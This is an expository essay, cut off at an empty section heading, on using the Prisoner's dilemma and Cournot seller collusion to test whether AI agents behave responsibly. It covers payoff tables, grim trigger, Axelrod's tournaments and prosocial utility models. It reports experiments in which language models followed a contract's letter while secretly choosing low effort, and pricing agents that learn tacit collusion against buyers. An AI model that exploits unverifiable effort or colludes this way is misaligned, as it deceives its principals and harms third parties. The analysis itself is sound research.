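# The Prisoner's dilemma and seller collusion as tests of responsible behaviour by rational AI agents

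## What the two games ask of an agent

In the Prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In seller collusion, a related problem from economics, firms that would otherwise compete keep their prices up or their output down, and so earn more at their customers' expense. Researchers use both to study how artificial agents treat others. In the Prisoner's dilemma, they look at whether an agent will give up some of its own payoff for the good of the pair, and in simulated markets, whether agents that set prices or quantities will collude against buyers.

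In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as a person, a firm, a pricing program or a language model with a task. Game theorists call an agent rational if it chooses the action that best serves its objective, given what it believes. A rational agent's objective can be selfish or altruistic.

### The Prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story, two robbers sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on firearms charges. Cooperation here means staying silent to cooperate with the accomplice, not cooperating with the prosecutor.

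Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know whether real players would reach the outcome that the new theory of games predicted. Early in 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect every time. Albert Tucker, a mathematician, later added the story of the prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Writers usually credit Tucker with the name as well, as did earlier versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). According to the entry's later text, the name does not appear on Tucker's original handout, and its earliest known use in print is by Luce and Raiffa in 1957.

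Any four payoffs produce a Prisoner's dilemma if they are in the right order. *Computational Transcendence* (Deshmukh and Srinivasa, 2022), a paper on designing agents that behave responsibly, uses 10, 6, 1 and 0. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (10). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (6), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). A game with this structure is a Prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

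If the other player cooperates, an agent gets 6 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If the other player defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. The other player faces the same payoffs, so if both take the dominant action, each gets 1, when each could have had 6 if both had cooperated.

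Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Either player can gain 4 by switching to defection when both are cooperating, but a player who switches to cooperation when both are defecting loses 1. A Nash equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone, and Flood and Dresher seem to have valued their game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games.

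The argument assumes little about the players. Each needs to know only their own payoffs, not what the other wants or will do, and neither has to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of a group who rationally pursue any goals may each achieve less than if they had not done so. For example, two charities, each buying for its own refugees, can both end up worse off by bidding against each other for the same scarce tents.

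An agent's payoff is what it materially receives, in money, points or years of freedom, while its utility is what it maximises. If an agent's utility is simply its own payoff, defection is dominant in a single round, so a rational agent defects. But if an agent valued the other player's points as much as its own, it would compare the totals, which are 12 if both cooperate, 10 if one defects and 2 if both defect, and cooperation would be dominant. What a rational agent will do therefore depends not only on the payoffs but also on how the agent values them and whether the game really ends after one round.

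### Responsible behaviour

Deshmukh and Srinivasa define responsible behaviour as choosing an action aligned with collective welfare even when the agent has a lucrative alternative that would benefit it individually. In a test, the presence of that alternative matters most, because a purely selfish agent would also help the group if helping were its most profitable option.

Lowering T from 10 to 5 and raising S from 0 to 2 would make cooperation dominant, because it would earn 6 points instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Every rational agent would then cooperate, including a greedy one, so an experimenter could not tell from their choices which agents are greedy. With the original payoffs, a greedy agent defects, because cooperating earns 4 points less than defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 point less if the other defects. An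 agent that cooperates must have some reason to accept that loss.

An agent may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for a reason other than the one the experimenter hopes for. It may have misread the payoffs, or it may expect to meet the same partner again and want to keep on good terms. It may also think that a partner much like itself will make the same choice, so that both will get 6 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)*, a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, takes this last possibility seriously because AI agents may often meet others built on the same underlying model. A single cooperative choice is therefore evidence of responsible behaviour, but far from proof. The experimenter has to know what the agent believed about the partner and the future before concluding much from it.

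### Collusion

Cooperation has been the good choice so far, but it isn't always. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats markets as the standard exception, because their efficiency comes from competition. According to the paper, collusion has no generally agreed definition, but the word usually refers to secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. Among sellers, it means keeping prices above the competitive level or output below it.

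Collusion is explicit if the sellers communicate and agree on it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) gives the textbook example of two merchants who, tired of undercutting each other, meet in a tavern and consider raising their prices together. Tacit collusion requires no communication. Each merchant notices that the other matches every price cut the next morning, and after a while both stop cutting.

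Economists and courts look for different things when identifying collusion. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) defines collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same if it does and to retaliate if it doesn't. Harrington likens this to a contract that enforces itself. Collusion in the economist's sense therefore takes more than one round, because rivals can only punish a price cut in a later round. A high price alone is not enough for Harrington, since sellers could lobby the government for a minimum price and buyers would pay more without any collusive arrangement among the sellers.

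Under American law, by contrast, liability depends on how the sellers reached their understanding. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, in the words of a judge whom Harrington quotes, "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete", and successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of overt communication. The law firm Winston & Strawn cites a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration (2025)* describes such self-enforcing pricing as generally lawful in most countries, and *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion (2026)* notes that many jurisdictions outlaw only explicit agreements. Two programs that learn to punish each other's price cuts can therefore collude in the economist's sense without their owners breaking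 American law, as Harrington reads it.

Courts are still working out what counts as an agreement when software links the sellers. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a case against Atlantic City hotels that had used the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit had earlier upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed*, the cases differed in whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the software pooled the rivals' confidential data. Both courts looked for an agreement among the hotels and did not treat high prices as enough.

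Whether the sellers talked, the legal test, is probably the wrong test of whether an agent behaves responsibly, because buyers pay the same high price either way. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) provides a more suitable test. It defines collusion as an outcome in which agents sustain payoffs above the Nash level at the expense of a third party, whose welfare falls below its own Nash level. The formal version also requires a punishment scheme, as Harrington's definition does, but it adds a separate welfare function for the third party.

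### Two sellers and their buyers

A simple market with two sellers shows how collusion relates to the Prisoner's dilemma. The sellers offer the same product and have no costs. Each brings either 3 or 4 units to market without knowing the other's choice, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. Economists call this kind of competition, in which sellers choose quantities, Cournot competition. *Institutional AI (2026)*, a study of collusion between language models, describes it as a standard setting for research on how sellers come to coordinate.

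If both bring 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If one brings 4 and the other 3, the price falls to 5 and they earn 20 and 15 respectively. If both bring 4, the price falls to 4 and each earns 16.

A seller whose rival brings 3 units earns 20 by bringing 4 and 18 by bringing 3. If the rival brings 4, the seller earns 16 by bringing 4 and 15 by bringing 3. Bringing 4 units is therefore dominant, so both sellers do it and earn 16 each, when they could have earned 18 each by bringing 3. With T = 20, R = 18, P = 16 and S = 15, this is a Prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means holding output down.

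If each seller chooses 3, they sell six units in total, which is what a monopolist would sell in this market, since no other total brings in more than 36. Even if the sellers could choose any quantity, 4 would still be each one's best response to 4. Choosing between 3 and 4 therefore means choosing between a half share in a monopoly and ordinary competition between two firms.

The buyers' gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With this demand, the first sliver of output is worth nearly 12 to some buyer, and each further unit is worth a little less, down to the last one sold, which is worth just its price. Adding up the differences between these values and the price gives half the square of the total output, which is 18 when the sellers bring 6 units, 24.5 when they bring 7, and 32 when they bring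 8.

| Units brought | Price | Sellers earn | Buyers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 18 | 54 |
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 20 and 15 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |

The sellers' best joint outcome is the worst one for everybody together. When they move from 3 units each to 4, the sellers lose 4 between them and the buyers gain 14. The buyers' gain of 12 on the original 6 units is a transfer out of the sellers' pockets, but the extra 10 in the total is new. It comes from 2 more units, which cost nothing to make, reaching people who value them at 5 on average. (Even 64 is not the most this market could yield. Twelve units at a price of zero would give a total of 72, all of it to the buyers, but no seller in this game can bring 6.)

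A seller that holds its output at 3 gives up 1 or 2 of its own payoff, depending on what its rival does, and makes its rival better off by 3 or 4. Judged by the players' payoffs alone, this is the same small sacrifice that cooperation requires in the original table, but it also leaves the buyers worse off by 6.5 or 7.5. An experimenter who scored agents only by how often they cooperate would therefore give colluding sellers a perfect score.

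Including the buyers also changes whether mutual defection counts as a failure of cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* counts an outcome as such a failure if some other outcome would leave someone better off and no one worse off. Bringing 4 units each is a failure if only the two sellers are considered, because both would prefer 3 each, but not if the buyers are included, because every other available outcome leaves the buyers worse off. The prisoners' story also leaves out other people who may be affected. If the two did rob the bank, their silence benefits them and perhaps no one else.

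### Measuring collective welfare

The definition of responsible behaviour therefore doesn't specify how to combine a group's payoffs into one measure of "collective welfare", or who belongs to the group. Three measures are common. The sum adds the payoffs, regardless of how they are divided. The Nash product multiplies them, so a very low payoff for one party greatly reduces the result. The minimum is the payoff of whoever fares worst. The table shows all three measures for both games, first with the sellers alone and then with the buyers added as a single party.

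| Outcome | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: one defects | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both defect | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sellers alone: 3 and 3 | 36 | 324 | 18 |
| Sellers alone: 4 and 3 | 35 | 300 | 15 |
| Sellers alone: 4 and 4 | 32 | 256 | 16 |
| Sellers and buyers: 3 and 3 | 54 | 5,832 | 18 |
| Sellers and buyers: 4 and 3 | 59.5 | 7,350 | 15 |
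| Sellers and buyers: 4 and 4 | 64 | 8,192 | 16 |

In the Prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation ranks first on every measure, which is much of the game's appeal as a test. The order T > R > P > S does not guarantee this. If T were 13, one player exploiting the other would produce a larger sum than mutual cooperation, and some authors rule such cases out by requiring R to be at least the average of T and S. When the partner defects, the measures favour different responses, because cooperating raises the sum from 2 to 10 but lowers the Nash product from 1 to 0. Under this definition, whether an agent that cooperates with a known defector is acting responsibly or merely letting itself be exploited therefore depends on the measure.

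With the buyers counted, the sum and the Nash product are both highest under competition. The minimum is still highest under collusion, where the worst-off party gets 18, but only because all the buyers are treated as one party. If they are instead treated as ten people with identical demands who share the surplus equally, each gets 1.8 under collusion and 3.2 under competition. Each is then worse off than either seller, so the minimum is also higher under competition. If some buyers would pay only 3, they buy nothing at any of the three prices and gain nothing, so the minimum and the Nash product are both zero whatever the sellers do. Anyone testing an agent for responsible behaviour in a market has to decide beforehand how to count the buyers, and reasonable people could decide differently.

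Deshmukh and Srinivasa face the choice of measure in their own three-player game, which they call collusion although it has no sellers. Each player chooses action H or action T. If all choose H, each gets 6. If two choose T and the third chooses H, the pair get 10 each and the third gets 2. If only one chooses T, that player gets 1 and the others get 6 each. If all choose T, they get nothing. The sum of the payoffs is higher when two players collude (22) than when all choose H (18). The Nash product is higher when all choose H (216) than when two collude (200), and Deshmukh and Srinivasa adopt it because it takes account of the disparity between the players. But the Nash product's ranking would reverse if the victim received 3 instead of 2, because the product for the collusive outcome would then be 300.

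Their game also differs from a market in ways that affect what it can test. The victim is a player, with its own move and a payoff in the table. The colluders have no reason to cheat each other, since either of them would drop from 10 to 6 by returning to H. Deshmukh and Srinivasa describe H as the dominant choice for an individual, but H is not dominant under their payoffs, because when exactly one of the other two players chooses T, choosing T yields 10 and choosing H yields 6. Each collusive pairing is a Nash equilibrium, as is universal H. A would-be colluder's difficulty in this game is therefore finding a partner, whereas a seller who wants to hold output down has to trust its partner to do the same.

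### Where the views part

There are broadly three accounts of how a rational agent could come to cooperate when defection is dominant. The first leaves the agent's objective alone and changes its circumstances, through penalties, supervision, or repeated play in which a partner can retaliate. The second changes what the agent maximises, so that the payoffs of others count as partly its own, as in the "computational transcendence" of Deshmukh and Srinivasa. The third keeps the agent self-interested and lets it commit to cooperating with those who will cooperate in return. Defenders of these accounts disagree about whether good conduct that lasts only as long as the incentive counts as responsible, what protects a cooperator from a partner who defects, and how much an agent has to know about others before it can safely cooperate. All three accounts run into problems when the agents are sellers.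 Retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's dilemma, but Harrington also identifies it as the mark of collusion. An agent that values others' payoffs will avoid harming buyers only if it values the buyers' payoffs too. A reliable commitment between two sellers to hold output at 3 units each is a cartel agreement.

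## The view that responsibility comes from incentives

The standard advice in game theory for getting agents to cooperate is to change the game rather than the players. In a single round of the Prisoner's dilemma, an agent that maximises its own payoff will defect, and appealing to its better nature won't change that. A fine of 5 points for each defection lowers T from 10 to 5 and P from 1 to −4, which makes cooperation dominant. The designer needs to know nothing about the agent's character except that it responds to payoffs.

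The economist Ken Binmore has defended this position for decades. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, follows Hobbes and Hume in assuming that "rogues or knaves will eventually appear" to exploit any loophole in an institution. Others see them prosper and copy them. A survey found that the share of Americans who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes had risen from 11 to 17 percent in five years. The head of the tax agency explained that people who comply "feel like chumps" when they see others cheating. Binmore expects that if the agency stopped auditing, public services would soon run short of money.

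Binmore thinks most people will make small sacrifices for strangers and a few will make large ones. He accepts that slightly more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play a Prisoner's dilemma. But he points to two surveys of experiments in which subjects decide how much to pay into a common pot, and with practice about 90 percent end up paying nothing.

Binmore argues that newcomers bring habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again and can punish a cheat. The Orma, an East African people, gave generously in one such experiment, which the anthropologist's assistants had immediately recognised as "harambee", the village collection for projects such as schools. Harambee has strict penalties for not paying, but the experiment had none. Other behavioural economists read the same generosity as evidence of a real concern for others, and Binmore replies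 that their models fail to predict what people do in new games. His evidence is about people who learn as they play, so it supports the advice less directly for an artificial agent whose objective is fixed.

### Whether a rational agent can cooperate in a single round

Binmore also objects to using the game as a test of responsible behaviour, because he holds that a game's payoffs must already include everything the players care about. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes his procedure for filling in the table. The modeller asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate. If he would defect, the modeller writes a larger number for defecting in that case. The modeller then does the same for the case where Adam knows that Eve is going to defect. If Adam would defect in both cases, and he is consistent, he will also defect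 when he doesn't know what Eve will do. If he cooperates after all, the numbers were wrong and he was not playing a Prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps he cares about Eve or about keeping his word, and the table left that out.

If this is right, no rational agent ever gives up utility for the good of the group, so it is a mistake to call cooperation a sacrifice in that sense. An agent that cooperates is doing what it most wants to do. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the game "trivial" and rejects the familiar appeal to what would happen if everybody defected. He used to answer silently, "I am not everybody; I am just me," when his mother asked that kind of question.

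Lehtinen accepts that players in a true Prisoner's dilemma defect, but denies that their choices define their payoffs. A player chooses once between two actions, without knowing the other's move. It never chooses among all four outcomes, so an observer can't infer its ranking of them from its play. Asking Adam what he would do if he knew Eve's move puts him in a different game. If that is allowed, one could equally ask him to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and he would choose mutual cooperation. For Lehtinen, payoffs represent preferences that a player already has, so an experimenter still has something to find out.

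The main reply to Binmore is that a test of responsible behaviour fixes only the material payoffs, whereas his payoffs are utilities in the sense used earlier, which the experimenter doesn't know. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, observes that experimenters usually specify the rules of the interaction (the "game protocol") carefully but make little effort to discover the subjects' preferences, although a game is not fully defined without them. Weibull argues that when subjects depart from the predicted equilibrium, the result counts against a combination of assumptions about their preferences, rationality and knowledge, not against the equilibrium concept alone.

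An experimenter testing for responsibility wants to learn the agent's preferences. The table with 10, 6, 1 and 0 is a Prisoner's dilemma in points, but it may not be one in the agent's utility. An agent that cooperates sacrifices points, and Binmore's own small sacrifices for strangers are of the same kind. His objection does not invalidate the test, but it limits how a success can be described. A rational agent that cooperates has acted on its preferences, given its beliefs, rather than overcome them.

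### Repetition and the grim trigger

Players who meet repeatedly can punish each other without an outside party to impose a fine. Suppose they play round after round with no known end, and each weights the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ relative to this round's. A low δ can mean that the agent is impatient or that there may well be no next round.

The simplest punishment strategy is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. If both players use it, each can compare continuing to cooperate with defecting.

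1. By cooperating throughout, it gets R in every round. The total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ).
2. By defecting now, it gets T once. Its partner then defects in every later round, so the best it can do is defect too and collect P each time. The total is T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives **δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

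The numerator is what a defector gains today, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls from today to tomorrow. In the standard payoffs the threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 1), or 4/9, where cooperating and defecting are both worth 10.8. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 60 and defecting 19. For the two sellers the threshold is (20 − 18)/(20 − 16), or 1/2, where both choices are worth 36.

The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by returning to cooperation alone. It is also harsh, because a single mistaken or misread move ends cooperation permanently.

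### A known last round

The calculation fails if both players know which round is the last. If they know there will be exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100 because cooperating then can't earn them anything later. In round 99, both know that they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate and they defect in that round too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to the first.

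The argument requires each player to be confident that the other is rational and that the other is equally confident about them. A small chance that the partner will reciprocate regardless can make it worth cooperating in the early rounds. Real players often don't follow the argument, and Flood and Dresher's colleagues didn't. The practical lesson for a designer is to keep players uncertain about when the game will end. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* also recommends splitting a single large exchange into many small ones where possible, so that a one-shot dilemma becomes a repeated one.

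### What the folk theorem promises

Grim trigger supports mutual cooperation, but similar threats can support almost any other outcome. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, any average payoffs they could reach through some pattern of play are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than it could secure against hostile opponents.

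In the standard Prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least 1 per round by defecting. The theorem therefore covers both mutual cooperation, at 6 each, and an arrangement in which one player defects every second round while the other always cooperates. The player who sometimes defects averages 8, and the other averages 3. The other player accepts this because refusing would bring permanent defection and an average close to 1. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

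So the theorem shows that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation, but not that they will, or how they would settle on one of the many equilibria. It also gives no reason to expect a fair one.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated Prisoner's dilemma, to find out which strategies do well in practice. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that cooperated at random half the time, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. The first tournament had 14 entries. The winner was tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 entries from people who knew the earlier result but not how long the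 matches would last.

Axelrod argued that tit for tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does, isn't designed to outscore its opponent, and is easy to understand. It can never outscore an opponent in a match, since it defects on a cooperator only after the opponent has done the same to it. It won the tournaments by doing fairly well against nearly every opponent, while more aggressive programs got into long runs of mutual retaliation.

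Sustaining cooperation with tit for tat requires a more patient partner than with grim trigger. Tit for tat returns to cooperation after its partner does, so the partner can defect in one round, cooperate while being punished in the next, and repeat the cycle. To make that unprofitable, δ must also be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 both in the standard payoffs and for the two sellers.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the replays, and a related but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, but different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

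The other programs also suited tit for tat. Programs cooperated 75 percent of the time on average, and many had been written with the first tournament in mind. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65 percent and tit for tat lost its lead. For example, when tit for tat plays a copy of itself, one accidental defection draws a retaliation, which draws another, and the two take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. The winner under noise cooperated less than the average program. In a field of 272 strategies, most of the top performers came from automated training. They cooperated well with each other and apparently exploited weaker strategies.

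Binmore goes further in a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. He objects that the folk theorem had already shown how cooperation could be an equilibrium, and credits Axelrod instead with drawing attention to evolution as a way of selecting among equilibria. Axelrod had simulated a population in which high-scoring programs became more common with each generation. Tit for tat ended up the most common, but with only a little over a sixth of the population. When another researcher started from all the simplest programs, those with at most two internal states, grim trigger usually ended up with more than half of the population. Axelrod had also mistakenly simulated a game with a fixed end, which has no equilibrium involving cooperation. The mistake did little harm because none of the 63 programs tried to exploit the last round.

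Binmore also reports longer simulations by Probst, in which new strategies kept appearing and "mean" programs eventually displaced the nice ones. The simplest mean program, tat for tit, defects until its opponent defects too, then cooperates until the opponent next defects. Two copies playing each other both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. An experimenter who watched only that pairing would record almost perfect cooperation, even though tat for tit defects forever against an agent that always cooperates.

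### The same threat sustains a cartel

Suppose the two sellers meet every day and each uses grim trigger, bringing 3 units until the other brings 4. If δ is at least 1/2, neither gains by bringing 4, and each earns 2 more a day than under competition. Harrington calls this kind of scheme of rewards and punishments collusion, and the same calculation supports cooperation between the prisoners. The condition on δ depends only on the sellers' payoffs, so the buyers' loss of 14 a day does not affect it.

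Changes that help players cooperate usually help a cartel too. Suppose a player notices a defection only after two rounds, so the defector collects T twice before the punishment starts. The threshold for δ rises to the square root of its old value, from 4/9 to 2/3 in the standard payoffs and from 1/2 to about 0.71 for the sellers. Publishing everyone's moves promptly would lower both thresholds again, so a designer who wants cooperation would publish them, while a competition authority might prefer to keep price cuts secret.

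Repetition therefore makes agents reliable towards partners who can punish them, which is not the same as making them responsible. The buyers in this market can't retaliate, but someone outside the game can act for them by fining sellers who hold output down. A fine averaging 2 a day per seller would cancel the whole gain from collusion. But incentives can only enforce a judgement about whose welfare counts. Whoever sets the fines must make that judgement first, to decide whether to penalise defection, as in the prisoners' game, or cooperation, as in the market.

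Some also dispute whether behaviour that depends on a fine is responsible. By Deshmukh and Srinivasa's definition it isn't, because once the fine is in place the agent has no better-paying alternative to turn down. A defender of incentives can answer that victims care about what agents do, not why. This is a good answer as long as the incentives cover every situation that matters.

### Contracts with gaps

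Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that incentives often can't make AI agents behave responsibly. In their leading example, two firms use AI agents to build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute something, but if nobody can verify how hard an agent works, both may do the minimum, and the project ends up worse than either firm would like.

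In the general argument, a mechanism is the whole set of fines, bonuses, bans and recommendations in force. Its cooperation gap is the difference between the highest total payoff the players could reach and the highest total in any Nash equilibrium between self-interested players, averaged over the possible states of the world. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is above zero for every mechanism available to the designer. It is at least the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest loss from any outcome short of the best.

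The theorem makes the strong assumption that, under every available mechanism, there are states with positive probability in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because even the best equilibrium in those states falls short of maximum welfare. The assumption therefore needs the most justification, and the paper proves that when defection is dominant, either of two conditions is enough for it to hold.

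Incentives can fail when some defection from the best outcome leaves the same verifiable record as cooperation. Any fine or bonus then applies equally to both, so it doesn't change the gain from defecting. With the standard payoffs, that gain is 4, however large the fine. Incentives can also fail when the designer can see the defection but can't punish it enough. With a maximum fine of 3, defecting on a cooperator still yields 7, against 6 for cooperating. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply where designers can verify what matters and set penalties as high as necessary. The fine of 5 at the start of this section works because both conditions hold there.

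Economists have long argued over how much such gaps matter. Maskin and Tirole held that parties who can't describe future events in a contract may still be able to forecast the payoffs, and can then write the contract in terms of those. Their argument requires, among other things, that the parties commit never to renegotiate, and critics have doubted that real parties can. In any case, writing contracts this way would not correct a fine that is too small.

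Huang and colleagues propose changing the agents. In their model, a prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all players. In the standard Prisoner's dilemma with no fine, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6 + 12λ to this agent and defecting is worth 10 + 10λ, so it cooperates if λ is at least 2. A fine of 3 for defecting, which is not counted in the total payoff, lowers the required λ to 1/2. An incentive too weak to work alone can therefore reduce how much an agent has to care about others to cooperate.

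The proof that prosocial agents can close the gap also depends on assumptions. The agents must be able to recognise the best outcome in each state, even where the contract can't specify it. If a single agent departs from that outcome, the total must fall, or stay the same with no gain to that agent. All the agents must also put enough weight on the total. Under these conditions the best outcome becomes an equilibrium, though worse equilibria may remain.

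The total also counts only the players' payoffs. By the paper's definition, the two sellers face a social dilemma in which holding output at 3 is the cooperative action. If λ is at least 2, they would hold output at 3 even in a single round without threats, because 18 + 36λ is then at least 20 + 35λ. If the total also counted the buyers' payoffs, no positive λ would lead the sellers to do this.

Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on five language models, in a Prisoner's dilemma with an added choice between high and low effort that contract enforcement could not detect. Under an enforced contract, models told to maximise their own payoff reached the best outcome in 39 percent of games, while models told to maximise the group's total reached it almost every time. The models maximising their own payoff mostly followed the contract's literal terms but chose low effort. In the ordinary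 version, without hidden effort, the difference shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

This fits the theorem, but "prosocial" here meant that the model was instructed to be prosocial. Models with neither instruction reached the best outcome in 9 percent of games without a contract and 87 percent with an enforced one. They also reached it in 89 percent of games with a contract they knew nobody would enforce, so much of the benefit may have come from discussing a plan rather than from the penalties.

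A prosocial agent is also vulnerable to selfish partners. Huang and colleagues warn that even one selfish agent can profit from the others' cooperation and cause it to break down. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's source code beforehand and work only with those they can verify are prosocial.

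## The view that agents should count others' payoffs as their own

A designer who wants prosocial agents still has to decide whose payoffs each agent should care about, and how much. In Deshmukh and Srinivasa's model, computational transcendence, an agent's "sense of self" can extend to others, whose payoffs then count partly as its own. The game's payoffs stay the same, and nobody has to fine, supervise or threaten the agents. An agent that values its partner's payoff highly enough will cooperate even in a single round, because cooperating maximises its utility.

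### Sen's rational fools

The model originates in a critique of economics by Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he disputed the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. *AI and the Sense of Self* (2022), an earlier paper on the model by Srinivasa and Deshmukh, repeats one of his examples, a conversation between two purely self-interested people. One asks the way to the railway station. The other points to the post office instead and asks the first to post a letter on the way. The first agrees, intending to open the letter and check for valuables. Real strangers seldom treat each other like this, and Sen thought they usually start from some basic trust.

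In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen also objects to using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, what they think should happen, and what they actually choose. He writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace the whole argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, collects Sen's definitions. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects your own welfare, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. A person who acts from commitment has a reason that doesn't depend on their own welfare, and may act against their own preferences. Sen called behaviour based on sympathy "in an important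 sense egoistic", because a sympathetic person takes pleasure in other people's pleasure and so gains by promoting it.

Computational transcendence is a model of sympathy. It changes what enters the agent's utility, but the agent still maximises that utility, so it cannot act against it out of commitment. The agent still has the single preference ordering that Sen criticised. According to Peacock, Sen later concluded that an extended version of the standard theory could accommodate sympathy.

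Scholars disagree about whether a model of responsible agents also needs commitment. *Rational Fools* proposes a richer structure in which people also rank their own preference rankings. Hausman (2005) replies in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* that a single notion of preference would serve Sen's purposes better, provided economists analyse the many factors that determine it. If Hausman is right, a designer can keep one utility function but should be able to explain what went into it.

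### Identity set, distance and elasticity

Deshmukh and Srinivasa's explanation has three parts. An agent's identity set contains itself and everything else it identifies with. This can include other agents, a nation or even an abstract cause such as human rights, as long as the modeller can represent it as a stakeholder that receives payoffs. The semantic distance, d, is how remote each member of the set seems to the agent, whose distance from itself is zero. For example, parents may enjoy the successes of other children in their community, but they enjoy their own children's more. The elasticity, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the agent's sense of self extends in general. *An Identity Based Agent Model for Value Alignment* (2024) compares the set to a circle of friends, where distance is the closeness of each friendship and elasticity influences the size of the circle.

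A member at distance d counts with weight γ to the power d. If the members receive payoffs π₁, π₂ and so on, and their distances are d₁, d₂ and so on, the agent's utility is

**u = (γ^d₁ × π₁ + γ^d₂ × π₂ + …) / (γ^d₁ + γ^d₂ + …)**

Suppose γ is 1/2 and the agent identifies with a friend at distance 1 and an acquaintance at distance 2. The agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1, the friend's 1/2 and the acquaintance's 1/4. If the agent receives 4, the friend 8 and the acquaintance 12, the agent's utility is the weighted average, (4 + 4 + 3)/1.75, or about 6.3.

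Dividing by the total weight makes utility a weighted average of payoffs. The divisor is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect what the agent chooses, but it puts agents with different elasticities on a common scale. Only the agent's own payoff counts if γ is 0, while every member of the set counts equally if γ is 1, however distant, because 1 to any power is 1. With non-negative distances, no other member counts for more than the agent itself.

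### Constraints and altruism

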